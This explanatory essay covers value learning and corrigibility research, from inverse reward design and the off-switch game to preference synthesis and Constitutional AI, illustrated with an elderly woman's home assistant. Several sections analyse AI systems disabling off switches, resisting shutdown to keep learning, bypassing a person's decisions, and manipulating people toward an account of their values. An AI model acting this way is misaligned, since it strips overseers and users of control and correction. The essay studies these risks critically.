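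To make this precise, let $w^*$ be the weights that Alice really wants the robot to place on features such as grass, $\tilde w$ the weights she writes down, and $\tilde M$ the environment she has in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average amount of each feature that the robot would encounter if it followed $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The probability of her writing $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi).$$

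The product $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ measures how good the resulting behaviour would be by the designer's true standards, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. So she is more likely to write weights that work well in the environment she is thinking about.

Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, which is the probability of each possible $w^*$ after taking the evidence into account:

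$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*).$$

Here $P(w^*)$ is the prior, the probability before she wrote anything, and $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over everything she could have written. In an environment without lava, the weight on lava has no effect on the exponential or on $\tilde Z$, because the amount of lava is zero whatever she writes. Her instruction therefore leaves the robot exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before.

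The same words can be more informative in a different setting. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the woman cares only about safety or that she cares equally about safety and company. She could have said "safety" or "safety and company". If she was only deciding whether to fit a bath rail, both instructions would have led to the rail, so the assistant learns nothing about company from her saying "safety".

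Now suppose she was choosing between a silent live-in carer, who provides 3 units of safety and no company, and friendly daily visits, which provide 2 units of safety and 3 of company. If she said "safety", she would get the silent carer. The formula with $\beta = 1$ gives her a 73 per cent chance of saying this if only safety matters to her, and a 12 per cent chance if company matters too. After hearing "safety", the assistant should be 86 per cent confident that only safety matters to her.

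Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. They compared a robot that followed the written reward literally with one that sampled possible true rewards from the posterior and chose a path that did well even under the least favourable of them. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

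The robot that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than the one that took it literally. It also did better when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. It headed for the cell that both sensors identified as a target. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer's reward used those numbers directly, but every method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target. The literal robot often went wrong because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The other robot had to infer the true reward from behaviour planned on terrain that the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to work out what to be uncertain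 about.

These were simulations with simple reward functions, and the researchers picked the flawed rewards at random or by hand instead of collecting them from real designers. The method will probably fail if no reward function the robot considers is close to the true one, and the model doesn't account for designers who make the same mistake every time. A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. An assistant that planned this way would turn down the lodger without finding out whether the woman would like one.

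One remedy is to gather instructions from several settings. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and combines these as evidence about one true reward. The researchers found that this reduced designers' work and gave better results. The woman could say what she wants from bath time, from Sunday afternoons and from the night after a fall, without making up one rule for all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would also be an important part of the solution.

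### What a question is worth

In active reward learning, a system chooses its own questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) applies this to stated goals. It assumes that the system has a prior over possible true rewards and can at least roughly compute the posterior. The true reward need not be one the designer could have written down. Once the system has a posterior, it can work out in advance how each possible answer would change its plans.

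Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to invite the lodger. If the woman objected to the carer only because of the kitchen, inviting the lodger is worth 10. If she doesn't want anyone living in her house, it is worth −20, since she would be miserable until the lodger found another room. The alternative is one more visit a week from someone she likes, which is worth 4 either way. Asking her would show which explanation is right, but it reduces the value of the outcome by 1 because she finds these conversations tiring.

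If $p$ is the assistant's confidence that she would welcome a lodger, the invitation is worth $10p - 20(1-p)$ on average. If the assistant asks first, it can invite the lodger when she says yes and book the visit when she says no, which is worth $10p + 4(1-p) - 1$.

| Confidence that she would welcome a lodger | Invite the lodger | Book the visit | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 4 | 6 |
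| 70% | 1 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 97% | 9.1 | 4 | 8.82 |

At 70 per cent, asking is clearly best. At 97 per cent, the assistant invites the lodger without asking, because it expects 9.1 from doing so and only 8.82 from asking. It stops asking at just under 96 per cent, when the remaining doubt multiplied by the harm a question could prevent falls below the value lost by asking. If a wrong invitation lost her 2,000 instead of 20, the assistant would still ask at 99.9 per cent, so even a first account needs to identify roughly which actions she couldn't undo.

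Asking adds the most value at 80 per cent, where it beats the best alternative by 3.8. At 50 per cent, where the assistant is most uncertain, asking adds only 2, because the assistant would otherwise book the visit and do no harm. So the question whose answer the assistant is least sure of is not always the most useful one to ask. For example, the assistant may have no idea whether she prefers marmalade or jam, but it has no reason to ask if the shopping order includes both.

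Even if she gives a misleading answer one time in ten, asking is worth 6.06 when the assistant starts at 70 per cent. It stops being worthwhile when her answers are right less than about 72 per cent of the time. An assistant should therefore pay attention to how it phrases a question and whether her daughter is in the room when it asks.

All of this depends on the assistant's confidence matching its accuracy. If it claims to be 97 per cent sure but is right only 70 per cent of the time in cases like this, it skips the question and gets an average of 1 instead of 7.2. This is a practical concern because the language models that Russo and colleagues tested often repeated one verdict where people were split. An assistant that treated that consistency as confidence would skip its questions in the cases where people's answers vary most.

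### An off switch works like a question

When a person can stop a plan, a system can learn about the plan from whether they stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this to explain why a system might let people switch it off. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The plan is worth $U$ to the human, switching the robot off is worth 0, and only the human knows $U$.

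A rational human allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. For the robot, the advantage of waiting over its best alternative is then

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}.$$

One term is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the other is the harm it would risk by acting immediately. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than doing either, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out to be good or bad. The same reasoning applied to the lodger, where a free and reliable answer could never have hurt the assistant.

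Suppose the lodger plan is worth either 10 or −20. If the robot is 70 per cent confident that it is worth 10, waiting is better than the best alternative by 6. At 97 per cent, waiting is better by only 0.6, and the advantage shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain. The game has no penalty for waiting, so a robot that is 97 per cent confident still waits. With a penalty of 1, it would go ahead.

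The robot also needs to believe that the human's decision is informative. If it thought the switch was pressed at random, it would have no reason to leave the switch working. The decisions of a human who makes mistakes are only partly informative. Suppose the woman gets it wrong one time in ten, by stopping a good plan or allowing a bad one. When the robot is 70 per cent confident that its plan is good, waiting is still far better, at 5.7 compared with 1 for acting. At 97 per cent, waiting is worth 8.67 and acting is worth 9.1, so the robot bypasses her.

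Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows the plan, then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| P(C),$$

where $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot waits when it is uncertain and she is discerning. It acts when it is confident and her decisions are erratic, and sometimes that is what we want. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

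*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot learns the human's preferences from signals. The robot never disables its off switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about those preferences.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. For example, an assistant that was unsure about everything the woman wanted would ask her permission even for routine tasks, such as boiling an egg. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

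### When there is nothing left to ask

The robot in this game can learn about the human's values only through the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three conditions for deference: the robot has no such source, its uncertainty is well calibrated, and it can learn something about its goal from people's interventions. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the game so that the robot can propose any plan for how to act on each of the human's responses, including but not limited to switching off when told to.

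Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this worry into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a system that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut the system down before it has learned the colour, arguing that if it lets them, they will fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The system may prefer this to guessing the colour. But it would do better still by staying on, finding out that the colour is red and making red paperclips. After that, people have no more information that is useful to it.

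In this example, uncertainty gives the system a reason to get information from people, but not to let them correct its goal, because it is certain about making paperclips and unsure only about the colour. If it can foresee that it will eventually learn the colour, it also has a reason to resist being shut down now.

The assistant can run into the same problem with the lodger. Suppose it asks the woman whether the cooking was what bothered her about the carer, and she truthfully says yes. The assistant is now certain that she would welcome a lodger. But the only spare room was her late husband's, and she can't bear the thought of a stranger sleeping there. Neither of the assistant's explanations included this. If she objects on the day the student moves in, the assistant may put it down to nerves, because it thinks she has already answered the only question that mattered.

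### Errors in the model itself

If the assistant's explanations had included the true one, becoming certain would have been harmless. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when a system's explanations leave out the truth. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a system tries to maximise a human's reward function without knowing exactly what it is.

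In one of Carey's examples, a system chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky plan's value and tells the system which plan to choose. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the system assigns the risky plan a value of 2 or 54. A faulty system takes the risky plan whatever the human says. The system is faulty and the risky plan is bad in 5 per cent of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the expected value. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected value is negative and the human does better to leave the system off.

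Adding an off switch doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. The faulty system receives the order to stop, but it values stopping at 0 and carrying on at either 2 or 54, so it carries on. The theorem about deference doesn't apply here, because it assumes the system draws correct conclusions from what the human does. More instructions would not bring the faulty system closer to the truth.

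If the programmers hard-code the system to obey shutdown instructions, the human can order the safe plan and then a shutdown. A working system follows the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it, starts the risky plan and gets shut down for 0, so the average is 0.9. But a faulty system will avoid receiving the shutdown instruction if it can. The programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a working system would shut itself down too. They could instead offer exactly what the system would have earned by continuing. In Carey's example, this works if avoiding the shutdown switch leaves the system slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding it leaves the system slightly better off, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.

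Checking the system's predictions doesn't always reveal the fault either. Suppose a human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the system records both as the same action. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, but when it takes over, it performs the worse action every time. The assistant could make this mistake if it recorded "asked her daughter to leave" and "asked her daughter to leave the shopping" as the same request.

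Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small, simple and ideally verified, and should still work if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The rest of the system should also have no incentive to remove it. Designing a reward function that creates no such incentive is difficult. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems in which an agent can shut down or permanently replace its own rewards. It proves that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all of a standard set of five criteria for corrigibility across that whole class.

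### How much doubt to keep

Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and worked on the off-switch game, replied to the objection about fully updated systems in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He argued that a system should start with a weak prior and learn gradually, and that absolute certainty about something false "should never happen". The paperclip system would have to start by giving zero probability to everything people want except paperclips. If its prior had included what people actually want, their alarm would count as evidence for those wants.

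Russell also questioned whether staying on to observe is a loophole. Observing is itself an action, and it might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the system is certain that people would allow it to observe, it has a reason to ask. If observing is harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

Yudkowsky replied that a system stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, which happens well before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule we currently know how to write would reach this point while its best guess was still far from human values. According to the essay, the central disagreement is whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

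The lodger example supports part of each position. When the assistant is 97 per cent confident that the woman wants a lodger, it hasn't ruled anything out, but it still invites the student without asking her, as Yudkowsky would expect. But suppose she protests when the student arrives, and a protest is 20 times as likely if she doesn't want a lodger as if she does. The assistant's confidence falls to 62 per cent. It now values the plan at about −1.5, so it stops and asks, as Russell would expect. If it had started at 99.99 per cent, its confidence would fall only to 99.8 per cent, and it would carry on. The assistant therefore has to keep enough doubt for one clear protest to change its plans.

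Russell suggests that even if a prior over human values misses the true ones, it might include something only 0.1 per cent different, and people would then still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had. This is true if the 0.1 per cent measures how much worse the outcome would be. It doesn't follow if the 0.1 per cent measures how much the two sets of values differ in everyday situations, because a missing value may not matter until a system starts optimising hard.

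A designer could require the assistant to reserve at least 5 per cent for the possibility that the woman objects for some reason it hasn't thought of. Its confidence about the lodger could then never exceed 95 per cent, and at that level asking is worth 8.7 and inviting 8.5. The assistant still wouldn't ask about everything. If the wrong biscuits would be a loss to her of only 2, a 5 per cent doubt means an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than the loss from bothering her.

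The reserve would also change what the assistant asks. Asking "Was it the cooking you minded?" can only help it choose between explanations it already has, whereas "Is there anything about having someone here that would bother you?" gives the woman a chance to mention her husband's room. An assistant that had only its two explanations would see no benefit in the open question, and one that expected no answer to reduce its remaining doubt would stop asking. Even an open question fails if the assistant misunderstands the reply, as in Carey's example of the two actions recorded as one, so the woman also needs a way to cancel the lodger that doesn't depend on the assistant's account of her, such as the phone number of the lettings agency.

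## Letting people's values guide how their values are learned

Suppose the assistant attributes every refusal to embarrassment about looking frail, and the woman tells it to stop guessing at her feelings and ask what the practical problem is. The assistant learns little from this about what she thinks of lodgers or walking frames, but it should now interpret everything she says about them differently. Her wish is a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences or about how others should interpret and combine them.

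An assistant that learns wishes like this can use what it has learned about her values to correct how it learns them. At first, it took her dismay as a sign that she hadn't wanted whatever had just happened. If she says she makes too much fuss about small stumbles, it should treat her dismay at them as weaker evidence of what she wants, including the dismay it recorded months ago.

Armstrong's research agenda details how meta-preferences could do this. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the agenda, introduces it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining the results.

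### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants, so Armstrong looks at people's mental models, the simplified pictures they use to think about a choice. A partial preference compares two situations in such a picture and holds everything else constant. In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong describes someone who would rather run than walk, and who may be thinking only about a monster behind them, or only about whether they will be home in time to meet a friend.

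*One-step hypothetical preferences*, another of his essays, makes this precise with a function $J$ that compares two sets of imagined situations, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = -J(B,A).$$

The sign of $J$ shows which of the two the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. $J$ is undefined for most pairs, because the person has never compared them.

Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental judgements as preferences is a normative assumption. This assumption avoids the earlier theorem because two people can behave identically but imagine different things. A woman who wanted to fall but always failed would have to imagine falling as the better outcome. As in the poker example, an observer would still have to work out what her thoughts stood for. Armstrong proposes identifying concepts by what they vary with in ordinary life, which may work for everyday thoughts but becomes unreliable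 in strange situations.

Some judgements combine many partial preferences. In *simple and composite partial preferences*, Armstrong asks whether he would give up one life to save a very valuable artefact in a cathedral. He considers how many people would enjoy the artefact, whether they would enjoy the cathedral just as much without it, and how much value the rest of the person's life holds. He decides against saving the artefact, but he wouldn't record that conclusion as one partial preference, because it came from several simpler ones that the system should record separately.

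One commenter doubted that minds contain such orderly preferences. Someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and the orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule for $J$. Armstrong answered that the preference depends on circumstances, so the two days involve different comparisons. The commenter accepted this but worried that such conditions are easy to miss, and suspected that preferences are only patterns people see in actions.

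### Short questions

At any moment, people are thinking about very few of their preferences. The woman has views about funerals and foreign food, but she isn't thinking about either while she looks for her glasses. Armstrong therefore includes the judgements she would make if something briefly raised the subject, such as a question from a friend or an item on the television. He calls these prompts one-step hypotheticals. They can introduce something new to her, but they must be short, and each must be the first in a short period, perhaps a week. Otherwise the system could gradually change her values instead of learning them.

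Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines someone pricing a small violin. Nobody could ask this person every hypothetical question about the price, so a system learning their values has to estimate the answers. The answers average about 5.5, but they differ between morning, midday and evening, and change when the question truthfully describes the violin as handmade. The average could be the person's real valuation, but they might think they judge better in the evening, or that the word "handmade" affects them more than it should. These meta-preferences help to decide which answers count.

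In practice, Armstrong expects a system to get one or two answers before the questions start to change the person's attitude. The system would have to learn from other sources that this person pays more at certain times of day, and correct for it. A commenter asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since we usually think people's opinions improve with more thought. This is a fair challenge to the whole restriction, because short questions protect the woman from a manipulative assistant but also favour whatever she says before she has thought about it.

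When another reader asked whether such questions uncover preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong said they do a bit of both. He expects contradictory answers, especially on unfamiliar subjects, and thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. For example, if the woman welcomes "a visitor" but refuses "a befriender", she may object to being visited out of charity.

### Weighing and combining

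The system next groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to cases the person never considered. A fear of a particular alley, for example, might become a general wish to avoid violence. It then puts the groups on a common scale and adds them up, giving a utility function, which is a single score for every possible outcome:

$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ scores an outcome by one kind of preference and $w_i$ is that preference's weight. Armstrong thinks contradictory preferences are rarely complete opposites, so a weighted sum will usually yield a compromise. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

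Adding scores works less well for preferences about what kind of person one is. If the woman's sense of herself depends on being both a good neighbour and her own boss, a lot of one may not make up for losing the other. For these cases Armstrong suggests a smoothed minimum, which stays close to the lower of the two scores. Scores of 8 and 2 have the same sum as 5 and 5, but their minimum is 2 rather than 5.

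Meta-preferences then change the weights. Armstrong illustrates this with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its preference for cubes being in the right bin rather than the wrong one has a weight of 20, and the same preference for eggs has a weight of 17. The robot's meta-preference for treating the two alike, which has a weight of 1, moves these weights to 19 and 18. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

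Meta-preferences can also correct the method itself, as they do for the same robot. The robot prefers that objects not travel along a conveyor belt towards the exit, but it has no preference between an egg on the belt and an egg elsewhere. Since these two groups aren't comparable, the procedure sets the average value of each to zero. An egg at the start of the belt therefore gets a value of +2, although none of the robot's preferences favoured putting it there. The robot also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, against preferences that don't involve the bins. Applying it removes the belt preferences, which also removes the +2 value.

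### A wish to worry less

Now suppose the woman has stopped going to a weekly lunch club. She misses her friends but is frightened of falling on the way. The assistant estimates the weights below. She tells it, "I want to worry less about falling." It gives this wish a weight of 4 and, as in the robot example, subtracts that from the weight of her fear.

| | Ordinary day | Icy day |
|---|---|---|
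| Seeing her friends | 6 | 6 |
| Risk of a real injury | −2 | −5 |
| Fear of falling | −7 | −7 |
| Total before her wish | −3 | −6 |
| Total with the fear reduced to 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Total if the wish also reduces the weight of injury | 3 | 2 |

Before she said this, the assistant would have had lunch delivered every week. Now it books a taxi to the club on ordinary days and still advises staying at home when the pavements are icy. A wish with a weight below 3 would not have changed the plan. Armstrong intends this, because a vague wish about the kind of person one would like to be should not automatically override a strong feeling.

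The last row shows what happens if the assistant applies the wish too broadly. She wants to worry less about falling, but she doesn't want a broken hip to matter less. An assistant that didn't distinguish her worry from her desire to avoid injury would send her out on the ice. Armstrong notes a similar difficulty with fears that people only partly reject. People don't want to be crippled with terror on a fairground ride, but a ride that felt perfectly safe would be no fun.

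"I want to worry less" could also be a request to remove the cause of the fear. The assistant should then suggest a companion for the walk or some balance exercises, and keep giving the fear weight until it fades. Or she may be afraid because she wrongly believes the council never mended the broken paving. Armstrong would have the system correct for false beliefs like this one. The three readings lead to different plans, so the assistant has good reason to ask her which she meant.

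### When preferences refer to themselves

People also have views about how to combine their preferences. A philosopher may want the result to be simple, and someone else may want to give less weight to opinions that change from day to day. Armstrong starts with a default method and lets these meta-preferences modify it, by an amount that depends on how strongly the person holds them. The procedure works from the top down, so each meta-preference affects only those below it.

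Without this ordering, some preferences would apply to themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is itself simple, so a rule favouring simple preferences would strengthen the wish that produced the rule. "I want complexity in my values" is also simple, so a rule favouring complex preferences could weaken it. Armstrong's method leaves out some self-referential preferences like these, and he lists them among its unsolved problems. He also has to guard against wishes such as "if a long theory convinces me, I want to believe it", which would remove the limit on long persuasion.

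Armstrong is more worried that when a machine gives people an account of what they really prefer, they will probably answer "no!", whatever it says. He suggests involving people in building the account so that they are more likely to accept it. He also raises the possibility of the system subtly manipulating people towards the account, if the account is quite safe. A commenter objected that people who discovered this would rebel more and trust the system less. The objection seems right, and acceptance won by manipulation would be no better evidence that the account is correct than giving in to nagging.

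### Objections to the synthesis

Wei Dai questioned the step in which a system extends partial preferences to every possible case. He values positive conscious experiences, but he can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, and he doubted that standard machine learning could. People approach such questions by doing philosophy, so he suggested first trying to understand what doing philosophy involves. Armstrong agreed that current methods were inadequate. He thought the problem belonged to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to, and said it might not be necessary to extend every preference to all cases before combining them.

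Moving the problem to another step doesn't solve it, because the woman's assistant may soon have to judge whether a talking robot counts as the company she values. When a concept breaks down, Armstrong suggests falling back on its associations. People who call a product "natural" often have in mind that it is healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and these ideas are easier to apply to a new technology. Similarly, "company" might be replaced by being listened to and being missed when away. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses his later work on how to extend concepts sensibly, as physicists did with mass after relativity.

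Dai also pointed out that many people have terrible meta-preferences. If there is a true moral theory, a system that faithfully follows such people could leave very little of the future governed by that theory. Armstrong replied that in those cases he would give people's ordinary preferences more weight than their meta-preferences, and that he was aiming for an adequate result because he doubted that an optimal one exists. But someone would still have to decide which meta-preferences are bad, and Armstrong acknowledges that designers may have to override people's views about how their values are learned.

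Other readers doubted that the result should be a utility function at all. One gave the example of someone who wants a robot to be corrigible and can score how corrigible any decision procedure is. To express this as a utility function over states of the world, that person would have to convert each state into a decision procedure and each score into a utility, and every conversion could introduce errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that preferences don't capture the rich meaning of human values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other.

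Armstrong prefers utility functions because they tend to survive when an agent modifies itself and are easier to move to a new agent or situation, though he doesn't claim that people have them. If values are going to settle into something stable anyway, he would rather start with an acceptable stable result than let them drift. This argument is reasonable for a very powerful system that can rewrite itself, but much weaker for a home assistant, which could ask the woman each week whether she wants an afternoon of company or of independence instead of ranking the two.

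Charlie Steiner liked the agenda more than most such proposals, but in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* he raised the practical objection that people are unreliable about how to reason from their own preferences, and often recommend principles that would be disastrous if a system applied them. He therefore trusted the result less with each extra level of such reasoning. He also thought the agenda had too many hand-designed parts, and compared it to early image recognition, where large models with lots of computing power eventually beat hand-designed features.

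### Comparing rival models of a person

Steiner develops an alternative in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays that ends with *Goodhart*. He starts from the fact that a person is a physical system. Nothing in the brain is labelled as a preference, so anyone who infers preferences must choose how to model the person. Two observers can agree on every fact about what a reluctant heroin addict does, yet one may say that the addict wants heroin and the other that the addict doesn't want it but has a compulsion.

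If there is no single true set of values, Goodhart's law can't mean that a proxy drifts away from it. Steiner restates the law as a conflict between interpretations of human values, where pushing the world to be extremely good by one interpretation often makes it bad by others. This changes little in everyday cases, because all sensible interpretations agree. For example, trainers once rewarded dolphins for each piece of rubbish they brought from the pool, and the dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. We can tell that the trainers wanted a clean pool without a theory of true values.

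Steiner suggests comparing interpretations by how much each helps predict what a person does, minus how complicated it is. This isn't sufficient, because the most accurate model of the woman might describe her nerve cells and contain no wants. Even among models that contain wants, people have views about which ones treat them properly. Steiner therefore wants a system to learn how people wish to be modelled and use that to choose between models.

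Suppose two models explain the woman's last year equally well. In one, she is a sociable person held back by fear, and in the other, she is a private person who enjoys a little company. A lift to the lunch club scores 6 under the sociable model and 4 under the private one. Moving to a busy retirement village scores 9 and −8. An assistant that is 90 per cent confident in the sociable model and averages the scores would recommend the village, by 7.3 to 5.8. On Steiner's view, averaging treats the models as rival guesses about a hidden fact, when both may be acceptable descriptions of her. The large gap between the village's two scores is a reason to avoid it, and the lunch club is good under either model.

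He wants a system to be cautious about any action that takes the world into conditions where such models diverge. He doesn't expect to find a wonderful future there, because in strange enough conditions the whole idea of a person's preferences stops applying. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially when people want AI systems to invent new technologies. This can also happen in a single home. If the woman has a stroke, neither model covers even the option of staying where she is. The assistant then has to rely on what she has said about how to decide in such cases, for example that she would want her sister to make the final decision.

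### Whether the circle is harmless

Steiner acknowledges that his approach is self-referential. The system needs a model of the woman to learn how she wants to be modelled, and it uses what it learns to choose the model. He thinks this is acceptable without deeper justification, and he is often right. If she says "ask me about practical problems first", her request means the same thing under both the sociable and the private model, and following it improves either one.

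Letting people's values guide how their values are learned can go wrong when the models disagree about the sentence that is supposed to decide between them. Suppose a person says, "Take me at my word." An assistant that already takes her literally will keep doing so. One that looks for hidden motives may interpret the remark as pride and look harder, so the same remark can reinforce both approaches.

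A simple rule shows how quickly this can happen. Let $x$ be the assistant's confidence that it should take her literally, and suppose that it reinterprets its records each evening and counts its own interpretation as fresh evidence. Its new confidence is

$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}.$$

An assistant that starts at 60 per cent confidence rises to 69, then 83, then 96 per cent over three evenings, while one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 4 per cent, even though she tells neither of them anything new. The two assistants start with similar doubts but end up nearly certain of opposite things, and each can cite her wishes in support.

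The error is counting an interpretation as evidence for itself. The assistant can avoid it by looking for something the two approaches predict differently. It could take her literally for two weeks and see whether she starts complaining that it misses the point. It could also, with her permission, ask someone who knows her well. These checks still depend on some interpretation, but not only on the one in question.

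Self-reference is also dangerous when following a wish would prevent later correction. The assistant should respect a sensible request like "Stop asking me how I feel." But if it treats the request as permanent and also stops noticing the user's complaints, it could spend the next ten years acting on a remark she made on a bad morning.

### Feedback that can be wrong at every level

Abram Demski's research agenda *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts from the problem that no level of feedback deserves complete trust. People may give wrong answers, wrong rules for interpreting answers, or wrong judgments about which rules are good. Adding another level doesn't help if the system treats that level as infallible. Demski compares this to learning a language. People correct one another's usage without having a perfect definition of correct usage, and a learner can come to use the language better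 than any of their teachers.

He wants systems to stay uncertain about feedback, and to be able to reinterpret old feedback when new feedback arrives. People should be able to comment on how a system reached an answer as well as on the answer. What the system learns at one level should also affect the others, so that a series of specific cases can overturn a general rule.

Suppose the woman tells the assistant to ignore her evening refusals because she is only tired. The assistant is 90 per cent confident that she is right. If she is right, an evening refusal matches what she wants half the time, and if she is wrong, it matches nine times in ten. Over the next week she turns down four things in the evening, and each morning, after a good night's sleep, she confirms that she meant it. The probability of four confirmations is $0.5^4$, or about 6 per cent, if she is right, and $0.9^4$, or about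 66 per cent, if she is wrong. The assistant's confidence in her rule should therefore fall from 90 to 46 per cent.

In Armstrong's top-down procedure, her rule about evenings would have determined how much weight her refusals got, and the refusals could not have counted against the rule. Demski's approach lets the rule and the refusals influence each other. But nothing in the system is fixed, so it is hard to prove that the process will settle, or that the result will be good if it does. His agenda is mostly a list of properties that a solution should have.

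### Constitutional AI

Developers already use written values to correct language models' outputs. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained on people's ratings to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They then showed it a principle chosen at random from a list of 16, and asked it to criticise its answer and write a better one. After several rounds, they trained a model on the revised answers.

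In the next stage, that model wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which answer in each pair better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a scoring model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. People wrote the principles but no longer had to label individual answers for harmfulness.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone. It was also less evasive, because it tended to explain its objections where earlier models simply refused. The first revision removed most of the harm. The written criticisms were sometimes inaccurate, and asking larger models for a criticism first made little difference to the quality of their revisions.

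Training for too long led to another case of Goodhart's law. The model became preachy, or added the same comforting phrases to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Bai and colleagues then rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. The model used the principles to correct its answers, but people had to notice that the principles themselves needed correcting, so only the lower of Demski's levels was learning.

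Anthropic has since moved from a short list to a long document that explains its reasons, the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says it expects parts of the text to look misguided in retrospect, perhaps even deeply wrong, and intends to revise them. Where the text is unclear, Claude is meant to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, given the explanations in it and what Claude understands of Anthropic's intentions. This resembles Steiner's wish for systems that interpret people as they want to be interpreted, and carries the same risk that a mistaken interpretation will seem coherent to the model that made it.

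The company addresses part of this risk. It asked Claude models for feedback on the constitution and wants to hear where they disagree, but it doesn't treat their agreement as strong evidence that the constitution is right, because training on the text helped produce that agreement. It also asks Claude to give not undermining human oversight priority over its broader ethical judgement, because training may have left Claude with flawed values that it can't detect. So although the constitution governs how Claude should interpret it, people can still correct both Claude and the constitution.

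Studies from 2025 show that models are still far from applying written principles reliably. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues found that principles describing good behaviour matched people's preferences better than principles describing what to avoid. But the models they trained with the constitutional method followed the prohibitions well and struggled with the positive principles. An instruction such as "respect her independence" may therefore describe what the woman wants better than "don't enter without knocking" but be harder for a model to follow.

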